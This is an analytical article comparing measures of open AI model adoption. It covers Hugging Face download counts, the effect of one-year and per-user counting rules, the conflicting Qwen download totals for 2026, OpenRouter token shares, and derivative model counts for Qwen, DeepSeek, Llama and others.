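An encoder turns text into numbers that other software can use. Companies use encoders to sort reviews into positive and negative, pick out names in documents and search for passages by meaning. Decoders, such as Qwen3-0.6B, instead generate text one token at a time.

Text encoders made up 45 percent of the 50 publishers' downloads, while text-generating decoders made up 9.5 percent. About half of the encoder downloads were for general models such as BERT, which developers often train further, and the rest were for versions already trained for a particular task.

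In a search system, the encoder gives each passage a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a shop's encoder turns the question "Can I get my money back?" into (0.8, 0.6). It has already turned two help pages into lists: "Refunds take five days" is (0.6, 0.8) and "We open at nine" is (−0.6, 0.8). The search program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results:

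- Refunds: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Opening hours: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The refund page scores higher although it has no words in common with the question.

Many chatbots search a company's documents in this way before they answer. Bourdois points out that such a system may use three encoders for each text-generating model:

1. A dense encoder finds passages with a similar meaning, as in the example.
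2. A sparse encoder gives weight to particular words, which helps with names and product codes.
3. A reranker reads the question together with each of the best passages and puts them in order.

The text-generating model then writes an answer from the top passages. If a new server loads all four models from the Hub, the encoders gain at least three downloads and the text-generating model gains one. The growth of chatbots has therefore increased downloads of encoders too. The company may download only the encoders and pay for a closed text-generating model through an API.

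This explains only part of the gap. Encoders had nearly five times as many downloads as decoders, more than the three-to-one ratio in Bourdois's example, and many chatbots don't search documents. People also use encoders for many tasks unrelated to chatbots, and some software has loaded the same encoders for years.

### Counting only a model's first year

*Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks models on the same site very differently. It uses Hugging Face's internal logs, counts at most one download of a model per user per day, and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. That cutoff reduced the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but kept 97.6 percent of the downloads. The main rankings also exclude downloads of models more than a year old.

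The table gives shares under this one-year rule. The first column of figures covers June 2020 to August 2025, and the second covers only models created in the last twelve months of that period.

| Publisher or country | Whole period | Models from the last year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
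| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Google | 6.5% | Not in top ten |
| Meta's "facebook" account | 4.6% | Not in top ten |
| LM Studio's community account | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | Not in top ten | 4.6% |

China leads the United States by only 1.3 percentage points among recent models, while 57.6 percent of the downloads went to publishers with no assigned country. The researchers assigned organisations to the country of their headquarters and left individuals unassigned. LM Studio's community account, which they classed as international, had a larger share than all American organisations combined. That account publishes quantized copies of other developers' models, so the country shares depend partly on who repackages a model.

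Other published counts give China anything from 5 percent to more than half:

| Models and period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All-time downloads of the 50 leading publishers, October 2025 | 5.2% | 56.4% |
| Downloads in a model's first year, 2020 to 2025 | 6.3% | 27.5% |
| Models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face's figure for "the past year", March 2026 | 41% | Not given |
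| Tracked list of language models, to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

The tracked list gives China the largest share because it excludes nearly all the older encoders, speech models and image models in which American and European publishers are strong. The 41 percent comes from Hugging Face's spring report, which doesn't specify which models it covers. That figure is more than twice the 17.1 percent in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, even though the periods probably overlap.

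### How the one-year rule favours recent models

Suppose an encoder came out in August 2020 and had 10 million downloads a year for five years, and a Qwen model came out in August 2024 and had 10 million in its first year. The encoder has 50 million downloads in total and the Qwen model has 10 million, but under the one-year rule they tie at 10 million. The encoder doesn't appear in the ranking of models from the last year.

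The Hub's growth adds to this effect. The site had fewer users during an older model's first year, so the rule often keeps the model's weakest year for downloads and discards the stronger ones.

The researchers chose the rule because models from before 2023 account for a disproportionate share of raw downloads, many of which come from automated requests like those for opt-125m. They also argue that a better or more efficient model normally comes out within a year.

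A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeats the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. In both cases, downloads became less concentrated among a few publishers after 2022 and more concentrated again in 2025. Without a limit, though, BERT, CLIP and other older models took a much larger share. The paper interprets this as a sign of automated requests, but genuine long-term use of old models would produce the same result.

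The rule also seems to work differently for the oldest models. BERT was on the Hub in 2019, so most or all of its first year had passed before the logs began in June 2020. Yet one version of BERT ties for first place over the whole period, with 2.9 percent of downloads. Hugging Face did not record models' creation dates until 2022, so the researchers may have used a later date for BERT and counted downloads from after its true first year.

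### Bourdois's objection

Bourdois called the one-year rule a very strong assumption and argued that it mainly harms models for languages other than English. Researchers replace English models often, so downloads move to newer models and still count. Developers working in other languages may stay with an old model. CamemBERT, a French encoder, has been on the Hub since 2019, and in October 2025 Bourdois expected it to reach about 10 million downloads that year. None of those downloads count under the rule. A newer version had been out for eight months, but people were still likely to choose the one they knew. Specialists in Spanish, Korean and Dutch had told Bourdois that this was very common.

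A reader replied that the download curves of most models they had checked flatten soon after release, with a few exceptions. If that is right, a one-year limit loses little. Hugging Face's spring report gives the reader's claim some support, finding that engagement with open models peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average.

Both can be right. A typical model may lose most of its users within months, but a few old models have so many downloads that they dominate the total. Removing their later years changes the ranking a great deal, even though it makes no difference to most models. The one-year rule is a reasonable way to find out which new models people are trying but a poor way to find out which models are in use, because a search engine that still runs on a five-year-old encoder uses it as much as before.

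This rule will increasingly exclude downloads of Qwen models too. Bourdois found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a fifth of Alibaba's downloads and was the most downloaded text-generating model on the Hub. It came out in September 2024, so the rule would exclude every download since September 2025.

The daily limit on each user also matters. The internal dataset has 2.2 billion downloads, about a twentieth of the total Bourdois collected a few weeks after the dataset ends. Repeated requests probably explain most of the difference.

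The gap between encoders and decoders is also smaller in the internal data. Among the most popular models, text encoders made up 76.8 percent of downloads up to 2022 but only 32.8 percent in 2025, while the share of text-generating decoders rose from 8.1 to 20.8 percent. Encoders therefore had about 1.6 times as many downloads as decoders in 2025, compared with almost five times as many in Bourdois's all-time counts.

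Small models still account for most downloads after this correction. The median download in 2025 was of a model with 406 million parameters, so at least half of downloads were of models smaller than Qwen3-0.6B. The mean was 20.8 billion because a few downloads were of very large models. In 2023 the median was 326 million and the mean 827 million, so the typical download changed little in two years, while people with powerful hardware moved to much larger models.

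### The Hub in 2026

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report found 2.96 million models on the Hub, according to The AI Wire. Of these, 85.6 percent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. In the spring report, only about half of models had fewer than 200. The Hub can't have changed that much in a few months, so the two reports must use different counts. The spring figure roughly matches the internal logs, in which 55 percent of models had fewer than 200 downloads.

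The spring report also attributes 49.6 percent of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. This is probably a mistake. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives that figure as the combined share of the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks.

The Hub's public counts are more concentrated than that. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8 percent of the group's downloads, and the top 100 had 53.4 percent. The most downloaded model was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small text encoder from sentence-transformers, with 255.4 million. These are presumably 30-day counts. Qwen3.8-27B had 6.7 million downloads in the month to 9 September.

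In the summer report, models under 1 billion parameters had 83 percent of all-time downloads among models of known size, and those above 100 billion had 1 percent. Bourdois's figure for models under 1 billion was higher, at 92.5 percent, but it covers only 50 publishers, so the difference doesn't necessarily show a shift to larger models. Even in the first seven months of 2026, models above 70 billion parameters had only 3 percent of downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. This puts companies such as MiniMax, which gets almost all its downloads from models of that size, at a great disadvantage in any ranking of the whole Hub.

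No model released in 2026 was among the year's 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. Some of those thirteen may be older, given the missing creation dates. A new Qwen model can therefore set records among language models and still be far from the top of the full list.

Ranking models by likes gives a very different list from ranking them by downloads, and only one model was in the top 25 of both. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months and 5,156 likes, or about 300,000 downloads per like. Kimi K3, a very large model that Moonshot AI released in July, had about 60 downloads per like. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), Hugging Face's autumn report found that Chinese models held most of the places among the Hub's most popular open models. It also found that Qwen3.8-27B had gained likes faster than any earlier model, with more than 13,000 in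 its first month. That record is for likes, although readers could easily take "most popular" to mean most downloaded.

Qwen's share of current downloads is much larger than its share of the all-time total. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads for the Qwen family in the first seven months of 2026, or about 292 million a month. Friedman's 3,000 models had about 2.8 billion in a month, so Qwen probably had around a tenth of the Hub's monthly downloads by then. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone had three quarters as many downloads as the Qwen family over those seven months. The other sentence-transformers models would have needed 495 million downloads between them for the group to match Qwen.

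## Why Qwen's 2026 totals range from one billion to three billion

Alibaba put Qwen's total downloads at one billion in January 2026 and at more than three billion in August. Hugging Face counted about two billion for the first seven months of the year, while *The ATOM Report* gives a cumulative total of 942.1 million up to the start of March. Most of these figures are compatible, because Alibaba's totals go back to 2023, Hugging Face's starts in January 2026, and the ATOM total leaves out several kinds of Qwen model.

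### The first billion

The earliest known claim of one billion is in Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026), filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange on 19 March. It states that Qwen models "surpassed 1 billion cumulative downloads on Hugging Face as of January 21, 2026". An Alibaba news release (2026), also dated 19 March, repeats the claim. The figure therefore covers downloads from one platform since Qwen's release, and it was two months old when Alibaba published it. Neither document lists the models included in the total.

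Xinhua had reported only 700 million downloads on 13 January, eight days before the one billion figure. Both figures were for Hugging Face and came from the Qwen team. An increase of 300 million in eight days would have required about 37 million downloads a day, but the models on the tracked list had 2.8 million a day in December. The two figures almost certainly cover different sets of models. The 700 million probably came from the tracked list, and the billion from Alibaba's publisher dashboard, which covers its whole account.

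*The ATOM Report*'s figures put total downloads of the tracked Qwen models at between 734 million and 757 million on 21 January, depending on how many of the downloads before 1 February fell in January. Alibaba's figure of one billion is about a third higher. Part of the difference comes from models that the tracked list excludes, such as Qwen-Embedding, for search, and Qwen-TTS, which turns text into speech. Slides from Alibaba Cloud show both as members of the Qwen family. The rest may come from Lambert and Brand's outlier filter, which Alibaba presumably did not apply.

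If downloads of the tracked models continued at February's rate, they passed one billion around 11 March, so Alibaba's claim was probably true on the narrower count as well by the time investors read it.

### Three billion in August

Hugging Face published its summer report, *The State of Open Models*, on 14 August. It counted 2,045 million downloads for Qwen in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* also gives a second Qwen total from the report, 2,061 million "including every repository", which is less than 1 percent higher.

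Alibaba had meanwhile told journalists by email that Qwen had passed three billion downloads. The email itself is not public, and news outlets disagreed about the period it covered:

- Rai, writing for Bloomberg on 15 August, reported three billion downloads "in the past six months".
- Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, gave the same period but attributed the figure to Hugging Face's report. So did 설 (2026), in *구글·메타 제쳤다"⋯中 알리바바 AI '큐웬', 6개월 만에 다운로드 30억회 돌파*.
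- Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* combined the two readings, with three billion "cumulative downloads over six months" on Hugging Face.
- DoNews' *千问模型全球下载量破20亿次登顶第一*, a short item with a notice that an AI model wrote it, kept the six months but gave two billion.
- China Daily and eWeek reported three billion as a cumulative total across all platforms.

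Alibaba's own wording supports the cumulative reading. In its 20 August statement on quarterly results, Alibaba (2026) wrote that people had downloaded Qwen models more than three billion times globally "to date". Qwen already had one billion downloads in January, so if it had gained three billion more in six months, its total would have been over four billion, and Alibaba would have had no reason to advertise the smaller number.

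Alibaba's January total and Hugging Face's count for 2026 also add up to about three billion:

1. Qwen had 1,000 million downloads on Hugging Face by 21 January.
2. Hugging Face counted another 2,045 million from January through July, which makes 3,045 million.
3. The first 20 days of January are in both figures. At 4 million to 9.6 million downloads a day, the overlap is between 80 million and about 190 million. Subtracting it leaves between 2,855 million and 2,965 million at the end of July.
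4. At the year's average rate, Qwen gained about 135 million more in the first two weeks of August. That brings the total to between 2,990 million and 3,100 million.

Hugging Face's two billion does not contradict Alibaba's three billion, because one is an all-time total and the other covers only part of one year. TNW compares them directly, treats the difference as an exaggeration by Alibaba, and concludes that Qwen leads by a smaller margin than the company claims. It also describes Alibaba's figure as about a third larger than Hugging Face's, when it is 47 percent larger.

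The mix-up exaggerates Qwen's lead in articles that compare its three billion downloads with Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million. On those numbers, Qwen has seven times Google's downloads and thirteen times Meta's. With Hugging Face's figures for all three, it has about five times Google's and nine times Meta's.

### What ModelScope might add

Hugging Face's count of 2,045 million downloads excludes those from ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models. Alibaba Cloud's slides list ModelScope among the company's commercial AI services.

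No public ModelScope total for Qwen seems to exist. Alibaba named no platform and gave no breakdown in its 20 August statement, so the description "across all platforms" comes only from the press. That description may well be correct, since Alibaba reported about twice as many derivative models in the same statement as Hugging Face counts on the Hub.

However, if Hugging Face alone accounts for about three billion downloads, as calculated above, then ModelScope's downloads are few, Alibaba left them out, or the true total is well above three billion. If ModelScope had 500 million downloads, for example, Qwen's total would be about 3.5 billion. "More than 3 billion" would still be accurate, but a company promoting its models would probably have chosen a higher number.

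A ModelScope total would also be hard to interpret, because Alibaba's announcements don't explain what ModelScope counts as a download.

### A larger count for 2025

One figure in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) is inconsistent with the other published figures. The paper reports more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the smaller Qwen2.5 models alone, counting only each model's first year. The main Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, so most of those downloads should fall before October 2025.

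On 1 September 2025, *The ATOM Report* counted 325.4 million downloads across all tracked Qwen models since 2023. Its outlier filter doesn't explain why Praas and colleagues have a higher count for a few small Qwen2.5 models, because Bourdois's unfiltered figures imply only about 510 million downloads for all of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1 October. A few models from one generation can't have more downloads than the whole family, so Praas and colleagues must have used a different definition of a download or of a Qwen2.5 model.

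Llama's totals differ in the same way. Praas and colleagues give more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, while *The ATOM Report* gives 476 million for all Llama models up to March 2026. National totals differ too. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from the project behind *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the source of Praas and colleagues' figures. The table lists 2.7 billion downloads for Chinese models and 1.7 billion for American ones. Each is about 2.35 times the corresponding ATOM total, even though the ATOM totals run several months later. The two ratios match so closely partly by luck, because the table includes kinds of model that Lambert and Brand leave out. Still, the match suggests that the larger dataset raises totals for all developers and does not favour Qwen in particular.

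Praas and colleagues note that their data include repeated downloads by the same user, and that some people may download a model several times to boost its count. But the Hub's counters also include repeated downloads, so these alone can't explain the gap. The larger dataset may include other publishers' copies of Qwen2.5, or requests that Hugging Face later removed as spam.

The article also lists the smallest Qwen2.5 model at 0.6 billion parameters, but that is a Qwen3 size, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model has 0.5 billion. If Praas and colleagues included Qwen3-0.6B by mistake, it would make little difference, since that model had only 108 million downloads by May 2026.

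### The totals side by side

All of these figures are for Hugging Face except possibly the last one.

| Date of count | Source | Models included | Period | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | Bourdois (estimate from shares) | Alibaba's Qwen repositories | All time | About 510 million |
| Mid-December 2025 | TechBriefly | Described as Qwen3, but probably all tracked Qwen models | All time | Over 600 million |
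| December 2025 | Praas and colleagues | Qwen2.5 up to 7 billion parameters | 2025, within a year of release | Over 750 million |
| 13 January 2026 | Xinhua | Not stated, probably the tracked list | All time | 700 million |
| 21 January 2026 | Alibaba | Not stated, probably its whole Qwen account | All time | Over 1 billion |
| 1 March 2026 | *The ATOM Report* | Tracked list | Since November 2023 | 942.1 million |
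| 14 August 2026 | Hugging Face | Qwen models | 2026 to date | 2,045 million |
| 14 August 2026 | Hugging Face | Every Qwen repository | 2026 to date | 2,061 million |
| 20 August 2026 | Alibaba | Not stated (nor is the platform) | All time | Over 3 billion |

Both figures in a growth rate should come from the same source. Comparing Xinhua's 700 million in January with three billion in August suggests a fourfold increase in seven months, but Alibaba's own figures rose threefold, from one billion to three billion.

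### From 154 million to 292 million a month

Hugging Face's total of 2,045 million downloads from January through July averages 292 million a month. *The ATOM Report* gives 153.6 million for February, 138 million less. The outlier filter can't explain the difference, because it doesn't apply to 2026 data. The remaining possible explanations are February's shorter length, the models missing from the tracked list, and growth in downloads after February.

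February has only 28 days. At the same daily rate, a month of average length would have had 166 million downloads.

The effect of the missing models is harder to estimate. Between 1 October 2025 and 21 January 2026, downloads from Alibaba's Qwen repositories rose from about 510 million to one billion, a gain of 490 million. The tracked models gained about 335 million, so the full account's gain was about 46 percent larger. If the same ratio held in February, Qwen as a whole had about 243 million downloads per average month.

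| | Downloads a month | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked models in February | 153.6 million | |
| Adjusted to a month of average length | 166 million | 12 million |
| With 46 percent more for other Qwen models | 243 million | 77 million |
| Hugging Face's average, January to July | 292 million | 49 million |

On this estimate, models missing from the list account for more than half of the gap and growth accounts for about a third. Downloads would have to rise by only 9 percent a month from January through July to average about 292 million. The tracked models' daily downloads rose much faster between December and February, by 39 percent a month.

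Growth could also explain nearly all of the gap. If Hugging Face counted the same models as Lambert and Brand, Qwen's downloads would have had to rise by about 26 percent a month, reaching some 525 million in July. That is possible, since they rose faster in the winter. But it fits poorly with Alibaba's January figure of one billion, which suggests that Qwen's full account had many more downloads than the models Lambert and Brand tracked.

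Missing models can't explain the whole range, because a count from mid-2026 shows that downloads also grew. MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026*, a blog post from a software company, gives Qwen 399.4 million downloads among the 1,000 most downloaded models on the Hub. That is 18.5 percent of the group's downloads, which implies a total of about 2.2 billion. Friedman found a similar total in July, about 2.8 billion for the top 3,000 models, apparently over 30 days, so MoClaw's figures probably cover 30 days too. If so, Qwen had almost 400 million downloads in a month, far above the average of 292 million, and counting its less popular models would raise the figure.

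Other publishers' copies of Qwen might also account for some of the difference. According to DoNews, Hugging Face's report gives an average of 39.6 million downloads a month for Qwen models in GGUF, nearly all of them copies from other publishers. If Hugging Face included those downloads in the 2,045 million, they would account for most of the 49 million that the table attributes to growth.

The higher total of 2,061 million covers "every repository" but is only 16 million above the main figure. Seven months of GGUF downloads would come to about 277 million, so the GGUF copies are probably either in both totals or in neither. The extra 16 million might come from small or experimental Qwen repositories that Hugging Face left out of the main figure.

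Sources also disagree about the period. eWeek and others give the first seven months of 2026, while The AI Wire says the report's data runs from January through August. If the count continued until publication on 14 August, the monthly average falls from 292 million to 274 million, and the part attributed to growth falls from 49 million to about 31 million.

Monthly download counts for each Qwen repository would resolve most of the uncertainty about why the totals differ. Hugging Face has these counts but has published only their sum. Lambert and Brand's daily records also cover models outside their list, so Lambert and Brand could probably calculate how many downloads Alibaba's whole account gained in February.

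### Which Google and Meta models count

Hugging Face's totals for Google and Meta seem too low to include all of their models. Meta's total of 227 million downloads in seven months averages about 32 million a month. In Bourdois's data for October 2025, Llama accounted for 9 percent of Meta's all-time downloads. *The ATOM Report* counts 323.7 million Llama downloads as of the start of September, which implies about 3.6 billion for all of Meta's models. At 32 million a month, reaching that total would have taken more than nine years, but the Hub has hosted models only since 2019.

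Hugging Face probably left out older Meta models such as the RoBERTa text encoders, which had nearly half of Meta's all-time downloads, though Meta's downloads could also have fallen sharply in 2026. The Llama models on the tracked list had been gaining about 25 million downloads a month, or 175 million in seven months, which is much closer to 227 million.

Google's total of 418 million probably has the same limitation. If Hugging Face counted only Google's main account, that total leaves out BERT, which accounts for most of the company's all-time downloads.

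Qwen's lead over Google's and Meta's recent generative models is large enough to be reliable. The headline claim that Qwen has passed Google and Meta as companies is less certain, because Qwen's total covers nearly all Qwen models, while the Google and Meta totals apparently leave out their most downloaded ones. No public monthly figure shows how much Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa would add to those totals.

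### Since August

Alibaba does not seem to have published a higher total between 20 August and early December 2026. Qwen's downloads on Hugging Face averaged 9.6 million a day from January through July, and the rate in MoClaw's count was 13.3 million a day. If downloads continued at a rate between those two, the all-time total would be between 4.1 billion and 4.6 billion by 5 December. The real number could be lower if Hugging Face has removed more old downloads, or if the July update to its library has reduced repeated requests.

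## DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Llama and Qwen under other measures of adoption

Qwen leads on some other measures of adoption, but not all. DeepSeek's models process the most text of any open family on OpenRouter, the main public source of such figures. People build more new models from Qwen than from any other open family, and researchers who use only one open family choose Qwen most often. Llama still leads in one count of mentions in paper titles and abstracts.

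### How OpenRouter counts use

OpenRouter gives developers access to open and closed models through one account. It sends each request to a company that runs the model the developer chose. OpenRouter counts the tokens in requests and answers, and a model's token share is its percentage of the total. In 2025 the service offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

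Tokens are better evidence of use than downloads, because a token is counted only when someone runs the model. Restarting a server adds no tokens, and the count rises with every question the model answers.

However, token counts give more weight to some kinds of work than others. A program that writes code may use a million tokens on one task by sending 50,000 tokens of a project to the model 20 times, while a person's short question may use a few hundred. Programming grew from 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens to more than half during 2025, according to Dataconomy. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* states that token volume is not a count of requests, users or spending.

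OpenRouter's figures cover developers who use models through OpenRouter. They leave out people who use a model maker's own API or app, companies that use models through a large cloud provider, and anyone who runs a model on their own machine. The public rankings also exclude requests that users keep private.

These gaps probably hurt Qwen more than DeepSeek. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models under 15 billion parameters were losing token share. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, objects that people can run such models on ordinary hardware with programs like llama.cpp and Ollama, without going through OpenRouter. Most of Qwen's downloads are of small models, so OpenRouter's data may miss much of its use.

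### DeepSeek and Xiaomi in January 2026

Aubakirova and colleagues added up the tokens for each developer's open models from November 2024 to November 2025:

| Developer | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.37 trillion |
| Qwen | 5.59 trillion |
| Meta | 3.96 trillion |
| Mistral | 2.92 trillion |
| OpenAI | 1.65 trillion |
| MiniMax | 1.26 trillion |
| Z.ai | 1.18 trillion |

DeepSeek models processed about two and a half times as many tokens on the service as Qwen models, although Qwen had several times as many downloads. Closed models processed about 70 percent of all tokens on the service.

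According to *The ATOM Report*, DeepSeek had 31.1 percent of open-model tokens in January 2026, and Xiaomi, a Chinese company best known for its phones, had 27.2 percent. All Chinese developers together had 72.7 percent, so Qwen had at most the remaining 14.4 percent.

Xiaomi's share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that the company had released only a month earlier. Its download count barely reflected this success. In May 2026 it was not among the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters, so it had at most about 3.8 million downloads, less than half a percent of the Qwen family's total in March.

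Price probably explains part of Xiaomi's rise. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* once listed a free version of MiMo-V2-Flash in second place, with 416 billion tokens compared with 552 billion for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dataconomy reports that free offers also raised the token count of a MiniMax model. Developers may move a large job to a free model for a few weeks and leave when the offer ends, so a high token share for one month doesn't necessarily mean they prefer the model.

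*The ATOM Report*'s monthly shares can also understate Qwen's use, because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten open models with the most tokens each month. If the tenth model processed 3 billion tokens and eight Qwen models processed 2.5 billion each, Qwen's share in the data would be zero even though its models had processed 20 billion tokens.

The same applies to Meta, whose share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. People were probably still using Llama, but no Llama model was in the top ten. The thirteen-month totals include all of a developer's open models, so they are a fairer comparison for Qwen. DeepSeek still leads by a wide margin in those totals.

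### OpenRouter in late 2026

DeepSeek's lead was even larger by the end of 2026. In the week of 30 November to 6 December, OpenRouter processed 235 trillion tokens, and two DeepSeek models accounted for 42.2 percent of them, according to 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026). The more heavily used of the two, V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 85.9 trillion tokens that week, about six times as many as all of DeepSeek's open models had processed in the thirteen months to November 2025.

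Seven of the top ten models that week were Chinese, but none was from Qwen or Xiaomi. DeepSeek and Z.ai had two each, and Tencent, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had one each. Qwen was also missing from the top ten in the week to 6 September. It was missing from the top five in July too, when Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held all five places.

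Xiaomi's position in the OpenRouter rankings changed quickly. Its best model was tenth in early September, with 2.35 trillion tokens. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) lists a newer Xiaomi model third in the week of 5 to 11 October, with 11.5 trillion. By early December, Xiaomi had dropped out of the top ten. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models by changing a name in their code, which may be why the rankings move much faster than download totals.

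Qwen does better when OpenRouter counts requests instead of tokens. It ranked sixth among all makers in the week to 6 December, behind DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google, Z.ai and Anthropic. DeepSeek had 30.6 percent of the 8.16 billion text requests, and the four leading Chinese makers had 43.9 percent combined, which leaves 13.3 percent for the other three. If Qwen was one of them, it had less than 7 percent, because it ranked below Z.ai. The ranking also covers closed models, so Qwen's share may include requests to models that nobody can download.

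The two rankings differ partly because DeepSeek's requests are longer. Its two leading models processed 99 trillion tokens, and the company received about 2.5 billion requests, an average of roughly 40,000 tokens per request. The average for all other makers was about 24,000.

OpenRouter also ranks models by how much developers spend on them for each kind of task. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, reports that writing code to implement software accounted for 16.2 percent of all spending on the service in late November. Non-Chinese models held seven of the top ten places for that task and Chinese models held three, the reverse of the token ranking for all tasks. The rankings can differ because developers may spend less in total on a cheap model even when they use it for more tokens.

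Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter processed 7.18 trillion tokens in the week to 24 November 2025, so its weekly volume grew about 33-fold in a year. New customers may use models differently from earlier ones, and some of DeepSeek's growth may come from this change in customers. Yicai Global also warns against treating the figures as shares of the world market.

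### One download by a hosting company

According to *The ATOM Report*, DeepSeek accounts for 47 percent of tracked downloads of models above 250 billion parameters, and Qwen accounts for 44 percent of those below 10 billion. Models above 250 billion parameters need powerful servers, so they are often run by companies that rent them to others. A single downloaded copy can then serve thousands of customers.

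If ten hosting companies had equally split the 14.37 trillion DeepSeek tokens used over the thirteen months, each would have handled about 1.4 trillion. If a hobbyist trying Qwen3-8B at home uses 100,000 tokens in total, it would take about 14 million such hobbyists to use as many tokens as one of those companies. The hobbyists would add at least 14 million downloads to Qwen's count, while the company might add one to DeepSeek's.

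A host may download the model many times because it has many servers and restarts them. But even if it downloaded the model 10,000 times, each download would represent as much use as about 1,400 downloads by hobbyists. DeepSeek can also serve its models from its own copies without adding to the Hub's download count.

The published totals show the same imbalance. DeepSeek had 128.2 million downloads by 1 January 2026, and OpenRouter had processed about 112,000 DeepSeek tokens for each one. Qwen had an estimated 635 million to 701 million downloads, and OpenRouter had processed between 8,000 and 9,000 tokens for each. The comparison between the two families therefore depends heavily on the measure used. OpenRouter does not record local use, so these ratios don't show how much people use downloaded copies.

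A reader of Interconnects objected to its download charts, arguing that one download of a large Moonshot model by a cloud provider could outweigh thousands by people trying a small Qwen model. The reply was that downloads are "still one of the best metrics we have" despite their faults, and that OpenRouter data were on the way. Lambert and Brand later added those data to *The ATOM Report*. Downloads remain useful for small models because people can run these models anywhere, whereas token figures come from a few companies that choose to publish them.

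### Derivative models

Qwen's lead is clearest in derivative models. Its share of new derivatives on the Hub rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, according to *The ATOM Report*. Llama's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent.

Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model. Someone has to choose a base model, change it and publish the result. The Hub has a label for the base model, which the publisher fills in with the original developer and model name. Lambert and Brand count a derivative if it meets three conditions:

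1. Its label names a model on their tracked list.
2. It has had more than five downloads since its release.
3. It is not just a copy in GGUF or MLX format.

The second condition removes unused models, but it is a weak test because a developer can pass it by loading their own model six times.

The spam that distorted the June 2024 figures got through this filter, which casts doubt on the report's claim that Qwen became the main choice as a base model "as early as June 2024". The same report shows Meta leading in derivatives during the second half of 2024. May 2025 is the safer date to use, because the report describes a steadier lead for Qwen from then on, with at least 40 percent of new derivatives.

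The filter probably misses some real derivatives too. If someone trains a model from Unsloth's copy of Qwen and names only that copy as the base, the derivative meets the first condition only if Unsloth's copy is on the tracked list. Qwen derivatives that companies train on private data and keep on their own servers don't appear at all.

DeepSeek does very badly by this measure. Chinese developers together had 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, so those other than Qwen had only about 1 percent between them. Yet in January, DeepSeek had 31.1 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter. The difference makes sense because developers can use DeepSeek's large models on rented hardware without modifying them. Few people have the hardware to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, whereas many can train a small Qwen model on a single graphics card.

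Most American releases above 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models, according to news.baeke.info (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report. A count of derivatives gives each of these releases the same weight as a hobby project.

### Alibaba's 300,000 derivatives and Hugging Face's 151,448

In August 2026, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, while Hugging Face counted 151,448 on the Hub. TNW treats the difference as another exaggeration by Alibaba. The two figures could also differ in scope, since CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, describes the lower one as covering Hugging Face alone. Derivatives on ModelScope would then account for the rest.

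Earlier figures complicate this explanation. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day to the Hub in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research. That is a total of 38,000 to 45,000, so the Hub had roughly 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of the year. But Alibaba was already claiming more than 180,000 in January.

| | January 2026 | August 2026 | Increase |
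|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's claim | Over 180,000 | Over 300,000 | About 120,000 |
| Hugging Face's count | 107,000 to 113,000 (calculated) | 151,448 | 38,000 to 45,000 |

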